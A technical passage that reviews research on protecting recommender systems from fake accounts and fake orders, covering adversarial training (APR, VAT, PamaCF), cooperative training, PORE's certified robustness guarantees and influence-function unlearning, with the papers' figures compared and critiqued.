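| Ana | (0.90, 0.10) | (−0.11, +0.15) | (0.79, 0.25) |
| Backpack | (0.80, 0.10) | (−0.17, −0.02) | (0.63, 0.08) |
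| Frying pan | (0.20, 0.90) | (+0.17, +0.02) | (0.37, 0.92) |

The backpack's lead shrinks from 0.46 to 0.004, and the loss rises to 0.691. APR then holds Δ fixed, computes the gradient of both terms and moves the original vectors to reduce the total. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, Ana's vector moves from (0.900, 0.100) to (0.937, 0.027). BPR alone would have moved it only to (0.923, 0.069). APR discards Δ after the update and computes a new one for the next triple. It normally starts from a model trained on BPR for a while, because disturbing vectors that are still random would be pointless.

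### A nudge is not a fake account

Fake accounts move the parameters only indirectly, through the rows they add to the training data, and nothing keeps that movement below ε. The movement is also in a different direction, because an attacker tries to raise one item, not to spoil the ranking of everybody's purchases. APR also trains on the fake rows, so if a fake account "bought" the promoted gadget, APR trains the model to keep ranking the gadget highly for that account even under disturbance. APR never disturbs a user's input history, unlike the adversarial training that protects sequential recommenders against altered histories.

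In *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense*, Wang, Lian and colleagues (2022) cite the finding in *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) that parameter-level training does not resist poisoning well. The 2022 experiments mostly support this. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings from 6,040 users, Wang and colleagues added fake accounts equal to 3% of the users to promote films with fewer than five ratings. The average attack put these films in the top 50 recommendations for 86.0% of users without a defence and 85.9% with adversarial training.

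If every fake account rates such a film, it has about 180 false top ratings and at most four real ones, so the model learns about the film almost entirely from false ratings. Making the model less sensitive to small changes in the film's vector can't correct that. Adversarial training did better when the promoted films were chosen at random from the whole catalogue, lowering their exposure from 23.9% to 15.5%.

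### The case that it helps anyway

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, argue theoretically that parameter-level training does help against poisoning. Their model has a single item that each user either likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). Each user's vector u varies around r ū, where ū is a fixed average vector, and the item's vector starts as the average of r u over all users. The system predicts "like" when the dot product of the user and item vectors is positive. An attacker may add fake users whose vectors have entries no larger than a set bound.

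The theorem compares two ways of continuing after some ordinary training. One further epoch (a pass through the data) of adversarial training leaves a genuine user with a lower chance of a wrong prediction than one further ordinary epoch, with or without fake users. This holds if ū is much longer than the scatter around it and if

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ)

where η is the learning rate.

The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because it compares models after the same number of epochs rather than after training has finished. Even with ε = 0, the APR loss is (1 + λ) times the ordinary loss, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so some of the proven advantage comes from faster training. The theorem also concerns prediction error, on the grounds that any attack must raise it, but an attack can promote an item while barely changing accuracy.

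The experimental evidence is more encouraging, though uneven. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested APR against four attacks, using matrix factorisation and LightGCN on three datasets. It reports 22 comparisons rather than 24, because one attack needed too much memory for the largest dataset. APR lowered the promoted items' exposure in 17 comparisons and raised it in four. Three of the four increases came from matrix factorisation on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, although the results there varied a lot between runs.

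### Does it cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes image recognition models less accurate on undisturbed images, but its effect on recommenders is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues found that APR raised matrix factorisation's Recall at 20 on clean data from 11.35% to 13.06% on Gowalla, from 3.76% to 4.09% on Yelp2018 and from 1.20% to 1.22% on the news dataset MIND. This is probably because the models were overfitting and the disturbance stopped them from relying on the exact values of their vectors.

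But Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell with adversarial training. In the MovieLens-1M experiment with obscure films, the Hit Ratio at 50 for films that users actually chose was 8.4% before the attack, 7.2% after it and 5.2% with adversarial training. APR also made SASRec less accurate on MIND in the LoRec experiments.

Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. In the experiments where APR helped, researchers chose the size of the disturbance from a range of values, whereas Wang and colleagues fixed the maximum at 0.03 as a compromise. The gains on Gowalla may also be overstated. The undefended model's NDCG at 20 was 7.16% on clean data but 8.17% on data poisoned by the DP attack. Fake accounts shouldn't improve a ranking by a seventh, so the clean baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. Anyone adopting APR would have to measure its effect on their own model.

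### VAT: stronger training for well-fitted users

APR uses the same ε for every user, although a typical attack affects only a minority of them. A large ε can worsen recommendations for users the attack would not reach, while a small one gives too little protection to those it would. *Improving the Shortest Plank* therefore introduces Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training (VAT), which sets ε separately for each user.

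The defender doesn't know which items an attacker is promoting, so VAT needs an indirect sign of which users are vulnerable. To find one, Zhang and colleagues trained matrix factorisation and LightGCN on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 epochs, recording every 30 epochs which users had a promoted item in their top 50. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at all ten checks. Most of the users affected at some point moved in and out of this group several times, so a platform can't look up vulnerability as a fixed trait.

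Users with a low training loss, whose purchases the model already fitted well, were, however, more likely to receive promoted items. Poisoning works through chains of association, for example from Ana to a tent, from the tent to a fake account that also "bought" one, and from that account to the gadget. A model that has learned Ana's behaviour closely has also learned more of these chains. In one example, the cosine similarity between the user's vector and the promoted item's was 0.76 for a well-fitted user and 0.53 for a poorly fitted one.

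VAT replaces ε with a limit for each user:

ε_u = ρ g(L_u), where g(L_u) = σ( [(L_u − L̄)/L̄]^(−1) )

Here L_u is the user's current loss, L̄ is the average loss and ρ is the largest disturbance allowed. The printed formula has the wrong sign, so it gives well-fitted users weaker protection when it is meant to give them stronger protection. A user with half the average loss gets σ(−2) = 0.12, while one with twice the average gets σ(1) = 0.73. Adding a minus sign inside σ corrects these values to 0.88 and 0.27.

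Even with that correction, g behaves almost like a switch. Users with below-average loss get a disturbance between 0.73ρ and ρ, while users with above-average loss get less than 0.5ρ. A user whose loss crosses the average from one epoch to the next moves abruptly between strong and weak disturbance.

### What VAT gains, and PamaCF

The tests used Gowalla (29,858 users), Yelp2018 (31,668) and a sample of MIND (141,920). The attack budget and the choice of promoted items followed the LoRec tests. Compared with the best rival defence in each test, VAT lowered the promoted items' exposure by a further 21.5% on average. It also improved accuracy over the undefended model by an average of 12.4%.

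In October 2024, the month in which the VAT paper appeared at a conference, the same group released another defence that varies the disturbance by user. Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering (PamaCF) comes from the theoretical study described above, where the largest useful ε grows with the length of the user's vector. The theorem's own limit is too loose to use directly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 1, it allows disturbances up to a hundred times as long as the vector. PamaCF keeps only the proportionality and sets

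ε_u = ρ σ( (‖p_u‖ − m)/m )

where m is the average length of all user vectors. A user with a vector of average length gets 0.5ρ, and one with a vector twice as long gets 0.73ρ. VAT and PamaCF may often favour the same people, because a longer vector widens the gaps between scores and so tends to lower the BPR loss.

The two papers report identical figures for the undefended model and for APR, so their results can be compared directly. For matrix factorisation, the table shows the percentage of genuine users who had a promoted item in their top 50, averaged over the five items.

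| Dataset and attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Yelp2018, random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Yelp2018, DP | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
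| Yelp2018, Rev | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| MIND, random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| MIND, DP | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

PamaCF did at least as well as VAT in every row, and VAT did better than APR. The absolute numbers are small. In the first row, an average promoted item reached about 44 users without a defence, 36 with VAT and 21 with PamaCF. For the random and bandwagon attacks on Gowalla, the difference between VAT and no defence is within the variation between runs. VAT and PamaCF were about equally accurate on clean Gowalla data, with Recall at 20 of 13.42% and 13.48% respectively.

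Zhang and colleagues also tested VAT against a version of the DP attack adapted to the defence. The detectors in the previous section were not tested this way. On Gowalla, the promoted items' exposure under VAT rose only from 0.028% with the ordinary DP attack to 0.033% with the adapted one. The best rival defence allowed 0.049%. They did not adapt Rev because it depends too closely on a particular loss function.

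### Three models that teach one another

Triple Cooperative Defense (TCD) uses three recommenders to generate extra ratings, rather than disturbing parameters. Wang and colleagues reason that real ratings are so sparse that a few false ones can dominate, and that adding trustworthy ratings would dilute the false ones.

All three models start with a few epochs on the same poisoned data. Then, in each round, the models take turns learning from the other two. Those two predict the ratings missing from the matrix and round their predictions to whole stars, and the third trains on the ratings where they agree. If one model predicts that Ana would give the gadget 1.8 stars and another predicts 2.3, the third trains on a rating of 2. After training, the platform needs only one of the models, so recommendations take no longer than before, but training takes at least three times as much computation.

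In the MovieLens-1M test where adversarial training had left exposure at 85.9%, TCD cut it to 3.1%. The Hit Ratio for films that users actually chose rose to 10.9%, above the model's 8.4% before the attack. The extra ratings evidently helped an ordinary model that had too little data.

However, all three models learn from the same fake accounts, and if they all absorb the same false association, their agreement will reinforce it. In *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested TCD against two stronger attacks of their own. CoAttack optimises all its fake accounts together, and GCoAttack does the same while TCD is defending. On MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users, TCD reduced GCoAttack's exposure for obscure films from 98.7% to 0.7%. On MovieLens-1M, it reduced exposure only from 99.8% to 86.4%.

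CoAttack was designed without considering TCD but still reached 80.5% of MovieLens-1M users under it, so adaptation to the defence explains little of this failure. TCD may have failed partly because Wang and colleagues, to save time, added only 20% of the agreed ratings on MovieLens-1M, compared with all of them on MovieLens-100K. With films chosen at random on MovieLens-1M, GCoAttack's exposure was higher with TCD (36.6%) than without it (at most 30.0%).

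### Attacks that carry over to unknown models

Fake accounts that attackers optimise against a stand-in model may work less well on the real recommender. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this drop in effectiveness by applying APR's idea to the attack. Its method, SharpAP, looks for the small disturbance to the stand-in's parameters that most weakens the attack, and favours fake accounts that still work under it. SharpAP can be added to existing attacks.

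Xie and colleagues added fake accounts equal to 1% of users to MovieLens-1M and measured how many users had at least one promoted film in their top 20. They drew the promoted films from the whole catalogue, so some users would have seen one even without the fake accounts.

| Model under attack | No attack | Rev | Rev with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as the stand-in | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% |
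| Matrix factorisation with BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% |

SharpAP added little when the attacked model resembled the stand-in model, but it raised exposure by about 30% over plain Rev on the two models that did not resemble it. Xie and colleagues report gains of 48% for BPR and 27% for the stand-in's type of model, but those figures match the increase compared with no attack.

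They then tried three defences: detecting and removing fake users, PamaCF, and APT, Wu and colleagues' 2021 alternative to parameter-level training, which adds the defender's own fake users to the training data. PamaCF worked best against Rev with SharpAP. On the BPR model, it lowered the share of users with a promoted film in their top 10 from 1.81% to 1.46%, still above the 1.25% that plain Rev achieved with no defence.

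That 1.46% includes users who would have seen a promoted film without the attack. Xie and colleagues state that plain Rev raised the BPR model's figure by 16% over clean data, which implies that these users make up about 1.08% of all users. By that estimate, PamaCF removed roughly half of the exposure that SharpAP caused. A similar calculation for LightGCN gives about 40%. The experiments did not include VAT, APR or TCD.

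## A guarantee against a bounded number of fake accounts: PORE

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for recommender systems, which guarantees a limit on the damage from any set of fake accounts up to a given number. Tests of VAT, PamaCF and TCD cover only particular attacks. The certificate works with any training algorithm and holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, its parameters and every genuine user's ratings.

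Jia and colleagues call PORE the first framework for building provably robust recommenders, although there were earlier guarantees. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami used ideas from prediction markets and online learning to limit each rater's influence on the predictions. According to IGERT, a US research training programme, they proved in 2008 that any recommender robust against n fake accounts must, in the worst case, discard about log n of information from each genuine rater. PORE loses information in a different way, by training each of its models on a small part of the data.

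### Many small recommenders that vote

PORE repeatedly picks s of the n users at random and trains an ordinary recommender on only those users' rows. To make recommendations for a user, it takes the top N′ items from every model whose subset included that user, counts how many of these models recommended each item, and shows the N items with the highest counts. It leaves out the other models because many recommenders can serve only the users in their training data. By default, N′ is 1 and N is 10, so each model contributes one item and the list contains the ten items recommended most often.

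Small subsets help because many contain no fake accounts. If 10 of 6,050 accounts are fake, a random subset of 500 has about a 42% chance of missing them all. The attack has no effect on a model trained on a subset without fake accounts.

Training many models on random subsets and combining their answers is an old technique called bagging. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) had already proved that bagging protects classifiers, which assign one label to each case. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, it could guarantee a correct answer for 91.1% of test images even if an attacker inserted, deleted or changed 100 training examples. A recommender needs a different proof because it returns a list, and several items on the list may be right.

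### The (e, r) guarantee

Let M be the matrix of genuine ratings and M′ the same matrix with up to e extra rows, which the attacker can fill in any way. For a user u and a chosen set of items I_u, the recommender is (e, r)-provably robust if

|I_u ∩ Top_N(M′, u)| ≥ r for every possible M′

In words, at least r items from the chosen set are in the user's top N whatever the fake accounts contain.

The meaning of r depends on how the set I_u is chosen. If I_u is the list Ana would see without an attack, at least r of those recommendations stay in her list during an attack. If I_u contains the items Ana later chose, r gives a minimum accuracy. Certified precision is r/N, and certified recall is r divided by the number of items in I_u. For example, if Ana later buys three items and r is 1 for a list of ten, her certified precision is 0.1 and her certified recall is 0.333.

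### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose there are 10 users and each subset has 2. There are 45 possible pairs, and 9 of them include Ana. The 9 models trained on those pairs each recommend two items to Ana. Of these models, 8 recommend item A, and no more than 6 recommend any other given item.

One fake account creates ten new pairs, but only one includes Ana. The original 45 pairs contain only genuine users, so their models and votes stay the same, and A still has at least 8 votes. Any other item can gain at most one vote, for a total of at most 7, so A remains Ana's top item whatever the fake account rates.

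| Fake accounts | Pairs that include Ana | A's votes, at least | Any other item's votes, at most | A certified as top item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 8 | No |

With two fake accounts, another item could tie with A, so the certificate fails. A successful attack would require both new models to recommend the same rival item to Ana. That may not be possible, but the proof can't rule it out for an arbitrary training algorithm.

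Manipulation is harder when each model recommends fewer items. If each model recommended only one item, A would get 8 votes and all other items together would get 1. The certificate would then hold against six fake accounts, because no rival could get more than 1 + 6 = 7 votes.

For larger subsets, the number of new subsets that include Ana is

C(n + e − 1, s − 1) − C(n − 1, s − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b users from a. Ana takes one place in the subset and other users fill the remaining s − 1. With n = 10 and s = 2, the formula gives 1 for one fake account and 2 for two, as in the table. The formal proof uses a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, to show that nothing is worse for A than every new subset voting for its rivals.

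### Guarantees for longer lists

If fewer than r items from I_u are on a list of N, other items must fill at least N − r + 1 places. PORE can therefore certify r items by showing that the r-th most popular item in I_u ranks above the (N − r + 1)-th most popular item outside it.

To push an item off the list, an attacker has to raise several rivals at once and divide the new votes among them. Suppose each model names one item and Ana's list has three places. Item A has 4 of her 9 votes, and five other items have 1 each. Three fake accounts could bring one rival level with A, but A would still be on the list. To remove it, three rivals would each need 3 more votes, which takes nine fake accounts, so the certificate holds for up to eight.

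When each model names one item, the general condition is

v_r > min over c of (V_c + W)/c

Here v_r is the number of votes for the r-th most popular item in I_u, and W is the number of new subsets that include the user. V_c is the total number of votes for the c weakest of the N − r + 1 strongest rivals, where c runs from 1 to N − r + 1. In the example, r = 1 and c = 3 give (3 + e)/3, which stays below 4 until e reaches 9. For each user, PORE uses binary search to find the largest r that meets the condition.

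### Estimating the votes

Training a model on every possible subset of 500 users from 6,040 is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues train 100,000 models on random subsets and estimate each item's share of the votes. They compute a lower and an upper bound for each share with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put a confidence interval around a proportion. To keep the guarantee conservative, PORE uses the lower bound for items in I_u and the upper bound for the items competing with them.

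The bounds have to be right for every user and item at the same time. PORE allows a 0.1% chance that r is wrong for anyone, and divides this chance among all the users and items. On MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and 3,952 films, each bound can have at most about a 4 in 100 billion chance of being wrong. If 4,000 of the 100,000 models recommend a film to Ana, its share is 4% and the bounds are about 3.6% and 4.4%. With 1,000 models and the same share, the lower bound would be about 1.2%, too low to certify much.

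The large number of models is therefore needed for the proof. Jia and colleagues found that far fewer models gave similar accuracy when there was no attack.

Strictly, the theorem applies to a vote over all possible subsets. A working system counts votes from only a random sample of those subsets, so two items with nearly equal vote shares could swap ranks by chance.

### Accuracy and cost on MovieLens

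PORE hardly changed accuracy when there was no attack. Jia and colleagues tested it with an item-based method and with matrix factorisation trained with BPR, neither of which is sequential. The table compares PORE's vote with a single model trained on all the data, for lists of ten recommendations.

| Dataset and algorithm | Precision, one model | Precision, PORE | Recall, one model | Recall, PORE |
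|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.176 | 0.178 |
| MovieLens-100K, BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.182 | 0.173 |
| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 0.324 | 0.363 | 0.118 | 0.119 |

The largest loss was about 5%, in BPR's recall on MovieLens-100K. BPR's precision on MovieLens-1M rose by 12%, probably because combining many models evened out their individual errors.

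The amount of computation is much harder to accept. On MovieLens-1M, training 100,000 models on 500 users each means processing 50 million user rows, about 8,300 times as many as the dataset contains. Training time grows in proportion to both the number of models and the size of the subsets, although the models can train in parallel. For MovieLens-10M, which has ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues reduced the number of models to 1,000. A platform that retrains its recommender daily would have to train all the models again each day.

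### How much accuracy PORE can certify

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, ran PORE on MovieLens-100K with an item-based recommender and lists of ten recommendations. The first row of the table gives ordinary precision and recall, and the other rows give their certified minimums.

| Fake accounts | Share of the 943 users | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.203 | 0.170 |
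| 3 | 0.3% | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Without fake accounts, an average list contained about two films that the user actually chose. PORE could guarantee an average of only 0.56 such films per user against three fake accounts, and only 0.15 against ten. These figures are lower bounds, so real attacks might do far less damage than they allow.

Larger subsets give better guarantees against one or two fake accounts, but the guarantees decline faster as the number of fakes grows, because each subset is more likely to include one. Jia and colleagues write that PORE can certify some items against a "moderate number" of fake accounts, and the theorem implies a limit on that number. Suppose every model trained on Ana's row recommends the same film. To remove it from a list of ten, an attacker must give ten other films as many votes, which takes ten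 times as many new subsets as included Ana before the attack. Once there are enough fake accounts to create that many, the theorem cannot certify any item for any user, whatever the training algorithm.

| Dataset | Users per subset | Most fake accounts for which any item can be certified | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 200 | 10 | 1.1% |
| MovieLens-100K | 300 | 6 | 0.6% |
| MovieLens-1M | 500 | 27 | 0.4% |
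| MovieLens-1M | 1,000 | 13 | 0.2% |

Jia and colleagues used subsets of 200 and 500 by default for their certificates, but 300 and 1,000 for the accuracy comparison above. The attacks on MovieLens-1M in the previous section used 60 or 181 fake accounts (1% or 3% of users), and PORE can certify nothing against them at either subset size. Smaller subsets would raise the limit on fake accounts, for example to 21 on MovieLens-100K with subsets of 100. But each model would then have less data to learn from, and Jia and colleagues expect accuracy to suffer if the subsets become too small.

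PORE is still a large improvement on the earlier certificate for classifiers. Jia and colleagues adapted that certificate to recommenders by treating each item as a label, but on MovieLens-10M the adapted version could not certify anything against even one fake account. They think PORE does better because it considers rival items jointly, and those items have to share the new votes.

Another likely reason is that the certificate for classifiers assumes that every model votes on every case. In the example with 10 users, one fake account appears in ten pairs, but only one of those pairs can vote on Ana's list. A proof that counted all ten as possible votes for a rival could never certify an item, because no item has more than nine votes before the fake account is added.

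### Hijacked accounts, existing fakes and promoted items

PORE assumes that genuine users' rows don't change. If the attacker in the example takes over one of the other nine users' accounts instead of creating a new one, the pair that contains Ana and this user may drop A and recommend a rival, leaving A and the rival with 7 votes each. One hijacked account can invalidate a certificate that holds against one fake account. The proof gives no guarantee if the attacker changes Ana's own row, because that row is in all nine pairs.

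The calculation of r also needs clean data. If a platform runs it on data that already contains fake accounts, it learns how much protection it has against e more of them, but not how far the existing ones have distorted its recommendations. Bounding that distortion would require a certificate that covers removing rows as well as adding them. Jia, Cao and Gong's certificate for classifiers covers deletion, but PORE's theorem covers only added rows.

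The most important limitation for commercial platforms is that PORE protects only against untargeted attacks, while people who buy fake accounts often want to promote something. If r is 3 on a list of ten, the attacker may be able to put a promoted item in one of the other seven places. Jia and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee against promotion, which would limit how many genuine users an attacker could get to see a chosen item.

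The existing theorem seems to allow such a guarantee in principle. Let I_u be the whole catalogue except the promoted item. If r equals N, the items in I_u fill the list and the promoted item is not on it. But this requires the item in tenth place to have more votes than the fake accounts can add. When each model recommends one item, the tenth item has at most a tenth of Ana's votes. On MovieLens-100K with subsets of 200, the number of subsets added by a single fake account is 27% of the number that originally included her, so the guarantee always fails. If each model recommended ten items, the tenth could have many more votes, and the guarantee might hold against one or two fake accounts.

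### Certificates since PORE

PORE lets each fake account rate the whole catalogue, which on MovieLens-100K means 1,682 films. Jia and colleagues suggested that a limit on the number of ratings would allow stronger guarantees, and Lai and colleagues put such a limit into their method. They create many random versions of the data by dropping each user with probability a and each remaining rating with probability b. A fake account has no effect on a version that drops either the account or all its ratings. If each of e fake accounts has at most τ ratings, all of them disappear with a probability of at least

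[a + (1 − a) b^τ]^e

For example, with a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and τ = 10, ten fake accounts all disappear from 39% of versions, compared with 35% if only users were dropped.

With at most ten ratings per fake account, this method raised certified precision on MovieLens-100K from PORE's 0.056 to 0.081 for three fake accounts, and from 0.015 to 0.018 for ten fake accounts. The comparison favours the newer method, because PORE's figures hold for any number of ratings per account. The limit of ten is also low. The average user in this dataset had rated 106 films, so the guarantee would not cover a fake account as active as the average user. The method still needs 100,000 models, and Lai and colleagues name the amount of computation as its main drawback.

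Certifying all users together might also improve PORE's guarantee. PORE calculates r for each user separately, as though the attacker could design different fake accounts to harm each one. But the same fake accounts have to work against every user, so PORE's average certified precision is probably too pessimistic. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates the largest number of a classifier's predictions that a single poisoned dataset can change. It also replaces random subsets with subsets chosen by a hash function, which limits how many models each false example can affect.

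*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) applies similar reasoning to networks in which an attacker adds false nodes, much as fake accounts join a platform. The exact calculation is too slow for large networks, so the method solves an easier approximation that still gives a valid guarantee. It certified more nodes, and against larger attacks, than earlier methods. Both collective certificates are for classifiers, and a version for recommenders would also have to handle lists of recommended items.

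PORE's greatest practical problem, the number of models it needs, might be avoidable. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* presents a way to limit the effect of both targeted and untargeted poisoning attacks without changing the model or the learning algorithm, so it does not need a vote. Many recommenders, including those that use BPR, are trained with gradients, so the method might apply to them, but large catalogues and sparse data could make the limits too loose to be useful.

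A guarantee about one property of a recommender can also give attackers a way to damage another. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied recommenders that guarantee a low average share of unwanted items. These systems predict how likely each user is to press "Not Interested" on an item, and they remove items whose predicted risk is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they use a held-out group of Q users and require

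(Q R̂ + 1)/(Q + 1) ≤ α

where R̂ is the average share of unwanted items on those users' lists and α is the highest share the platform will accept.

Coordinated users can raise R̂ by pressing the button on items they don't mind. The system then has to filter more strictly for everyone. The guarantee still holds, and other users may see fewer unwanted items, but they also lose items they would have liked. In tests on data from the video platform Kuaishou, 40 users (about 1% of the total) lowered other users' NDCG by up to 20% while reporting at most 1% of the items they saw. So few users could have such a large effect because genuine reports are very rare.

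The group could not use its reports to suppress a chosen category of videos, because the threshold applies to all videos. De Toni and colleagues reduced the damage by setting a separate threshold for each user, so one person's reports no longer determine how strictly the system filters another person's list.

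## Fake orders inside real accounts: repairing a model already trained on them

A fake order is a false purchase or click inside a real customer's history. In a sequential recommender, it immediately distorts that customer's recommendations, then enters the training data at the next update. Suppose somebody replaces the camping stove in Ana's history with the gadget. If the platform trains on the whole history, the sliding window produces four training pairs.

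| Input | Target | False part |
|---|---|---|
| tent | sleeping bag | none |
| tent, sleeping bag | gadget | target |
| tent, sleeping bag, gadget | headlamp | input |
| tent, sleeping bag, gadget, headlamp | water filter | input |

One false item spoils three of the four pairs, so what began as profile pollution has become poisoning.

The defences described so far fit this case badly. Deleting Ana's account from the training data would discard four genuine purchases along with the fake one. LoRec's weights also apply to whole users, and PORE's certificate assumes that genuine users' rows don't change.

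### What one or two false items per history can do

*Potent but Stealthy* (Su, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such changes can promote an item. Its attack, CREAT, is allowed to alter 10% of the training histories, replacing at most two items in each history on MovieLens and at most one on Amazon Beauty, where histories average nine items. On MovieLens-1M, this comes to about 1,200 of a million interactions. CREAT's Pattern Balanced Rewarding Policy (PBRP) rewards changes that strongly affect the model but barely shift the statistics of the history. The attacker knows the model's design and loss function, or has a close copy of the model.

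The table shows the percentage of users whose top ten included the promoted item after the recommender trained on the altered data. NARM is an older sequential recommender.

| Dataset and model | No attack | Best earlier attack | CREAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NARM | 1.7 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| MovieLens-1M, BERT4Rec | 1.3 | 10.7 | 14.9 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.3 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.0 | 1.1 | 26.0 |
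| MovieLens-20M, NARM | 2.2 | 22.1 | 30.4 |
| MovieLens-20M, BERT4Rec | 0.5 | 24.3 | 26.3 |

These promoted items were moderately popular. For the least popular items, exposure rose from zero to between 1% and 20%. Fake accounts achieved far less in the LoRec tests, but those attackers knew nothing about the recommender. All the attacks reduced overall accuracy, but CREAT reduced it least, so a platform that monitors only accuracy could easily miss a CREAT attack.

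Su and colleagues tested one defence, a form of adversarial training designed for altered histories. It reduced the exposure gained by the CREAT attack by about 27%, and by three other attacks by 39% to 56%. The promoted item still reached 8.3% of users on NARM and 7.9% on BERT4Rec with the defence in place. These figures imply about 11% without it. No result in the table matches that, so it isn't clear which dataset or item the figures refer to.

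### Estimating a model that never saw the purchase

If the defence fails, the platform has a model that has already learned from the false items. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though specified data had never been in its training set. The most direct way is to retrain without those data. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model instead. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted this technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. For a training example z, the estimate is

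θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

θ̂ is the trained parameters, θ̂₋z is the parameters that training without z would have produced, and n is the number of examples. ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient of the loss on z. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss and measures how sharply that loss curves as the parameters change. To derive the formula, we reduce the weight of z very slightly, find how fast the parameters move, and assume that they keep moving at that rate until the weight reaches zero.

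Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its score for the gadget after a tent purchase. Ten customers have bought a tent. For each customer, y is 1 if the next purchase was the gadget and 0 otherwise, and the loss is ½(θ − y)². Training sets θ to the average of y. If the only gadget purchase is fake, the trained value θ̂ is 0.1. The gradient for that purchase is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and H is 1, so the estimated change is −0.9/10 = −0.09 and the repaired score is 0.01. Retraining on the other nine customers would give exactly 0.

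The counterfactual here is the set of parameters that the same training procedure would have produced if one training record had been missing and all the others had stayed the same. It doesn't cover what Ana would have bought, or what a fixed model would recommend for a different history, which is the subject of counterfactual recommendation. It also leaves out feedback. Without the gadget in her history, Ana might have seen different recommendations and bought something other than the headlamp, but the calculation keeps her headlamp purchase in the data.

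### Where the estimate fails

With four fake purchases among the ten, the error is much larger.

| Fake purchases | Score before repair | Influence estimate | Rescaled estimate | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0 |

The formula underestimates the change because it leaves H fixed, although removing an example also removes its contribution to H. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this separately for each example. In simple models, it divides each estimate by 1 − h, where h measures how much that example contributes to H. Here h is 0.1, and the correction is exact for one fake purchase. It helps only a little with four, because it ignores their combined effect.

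In tests on images, text and sound, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The ordinary formula typically underestimated the effect of the removal, and the error was larger when there were fewer examples per parameter. Recommenders have a vector for every item and often for every user, so they may have few enough examples per parameter for the error to be large. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) describes the same underestimation for groups of examples and for single examples with a large effect. The formula is likely to underestimate the effect of a group of fake orders that promote one item.

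The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, which has only one minimum. Neural recommenders don't meet this condition. Koh and Liang found that the estimates were still informative for a small image-recognition network, but their accuracy isn't guaranteed when the assumption fails.

Removing an interaction is also difficult because it can appear in several training pairs. In Ana's pairs, the gadget is the target once and part of the input twice. Dropping only the pair where it is the target leaves the other two uncorrected. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function*, call this kind of effect spillover. Their method, IFRU, adds the change in loss on all remaining examples whose calculation depended on the removed data. They developed it for LightGCN, where deleting one purchase changes the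 vectors computed for neighbouring users and items, and left sequential models to future work.

### How DITaR finds suspicious orders

In *Unbiased Rectification for Sequential Recommender Systems Under Fake Orders*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) developed DITaR (Dual-view Identification and Targeted Rectification), a repair method for sequential models. They simulated three kinds of manipulation, none of which changes the length of the history. Repetitive orders fill several consecutive positions with one item, as in click farming. Semantic orders replace a purchase with an unrelated one. Sequential orders swap two non-adjacent purchases.

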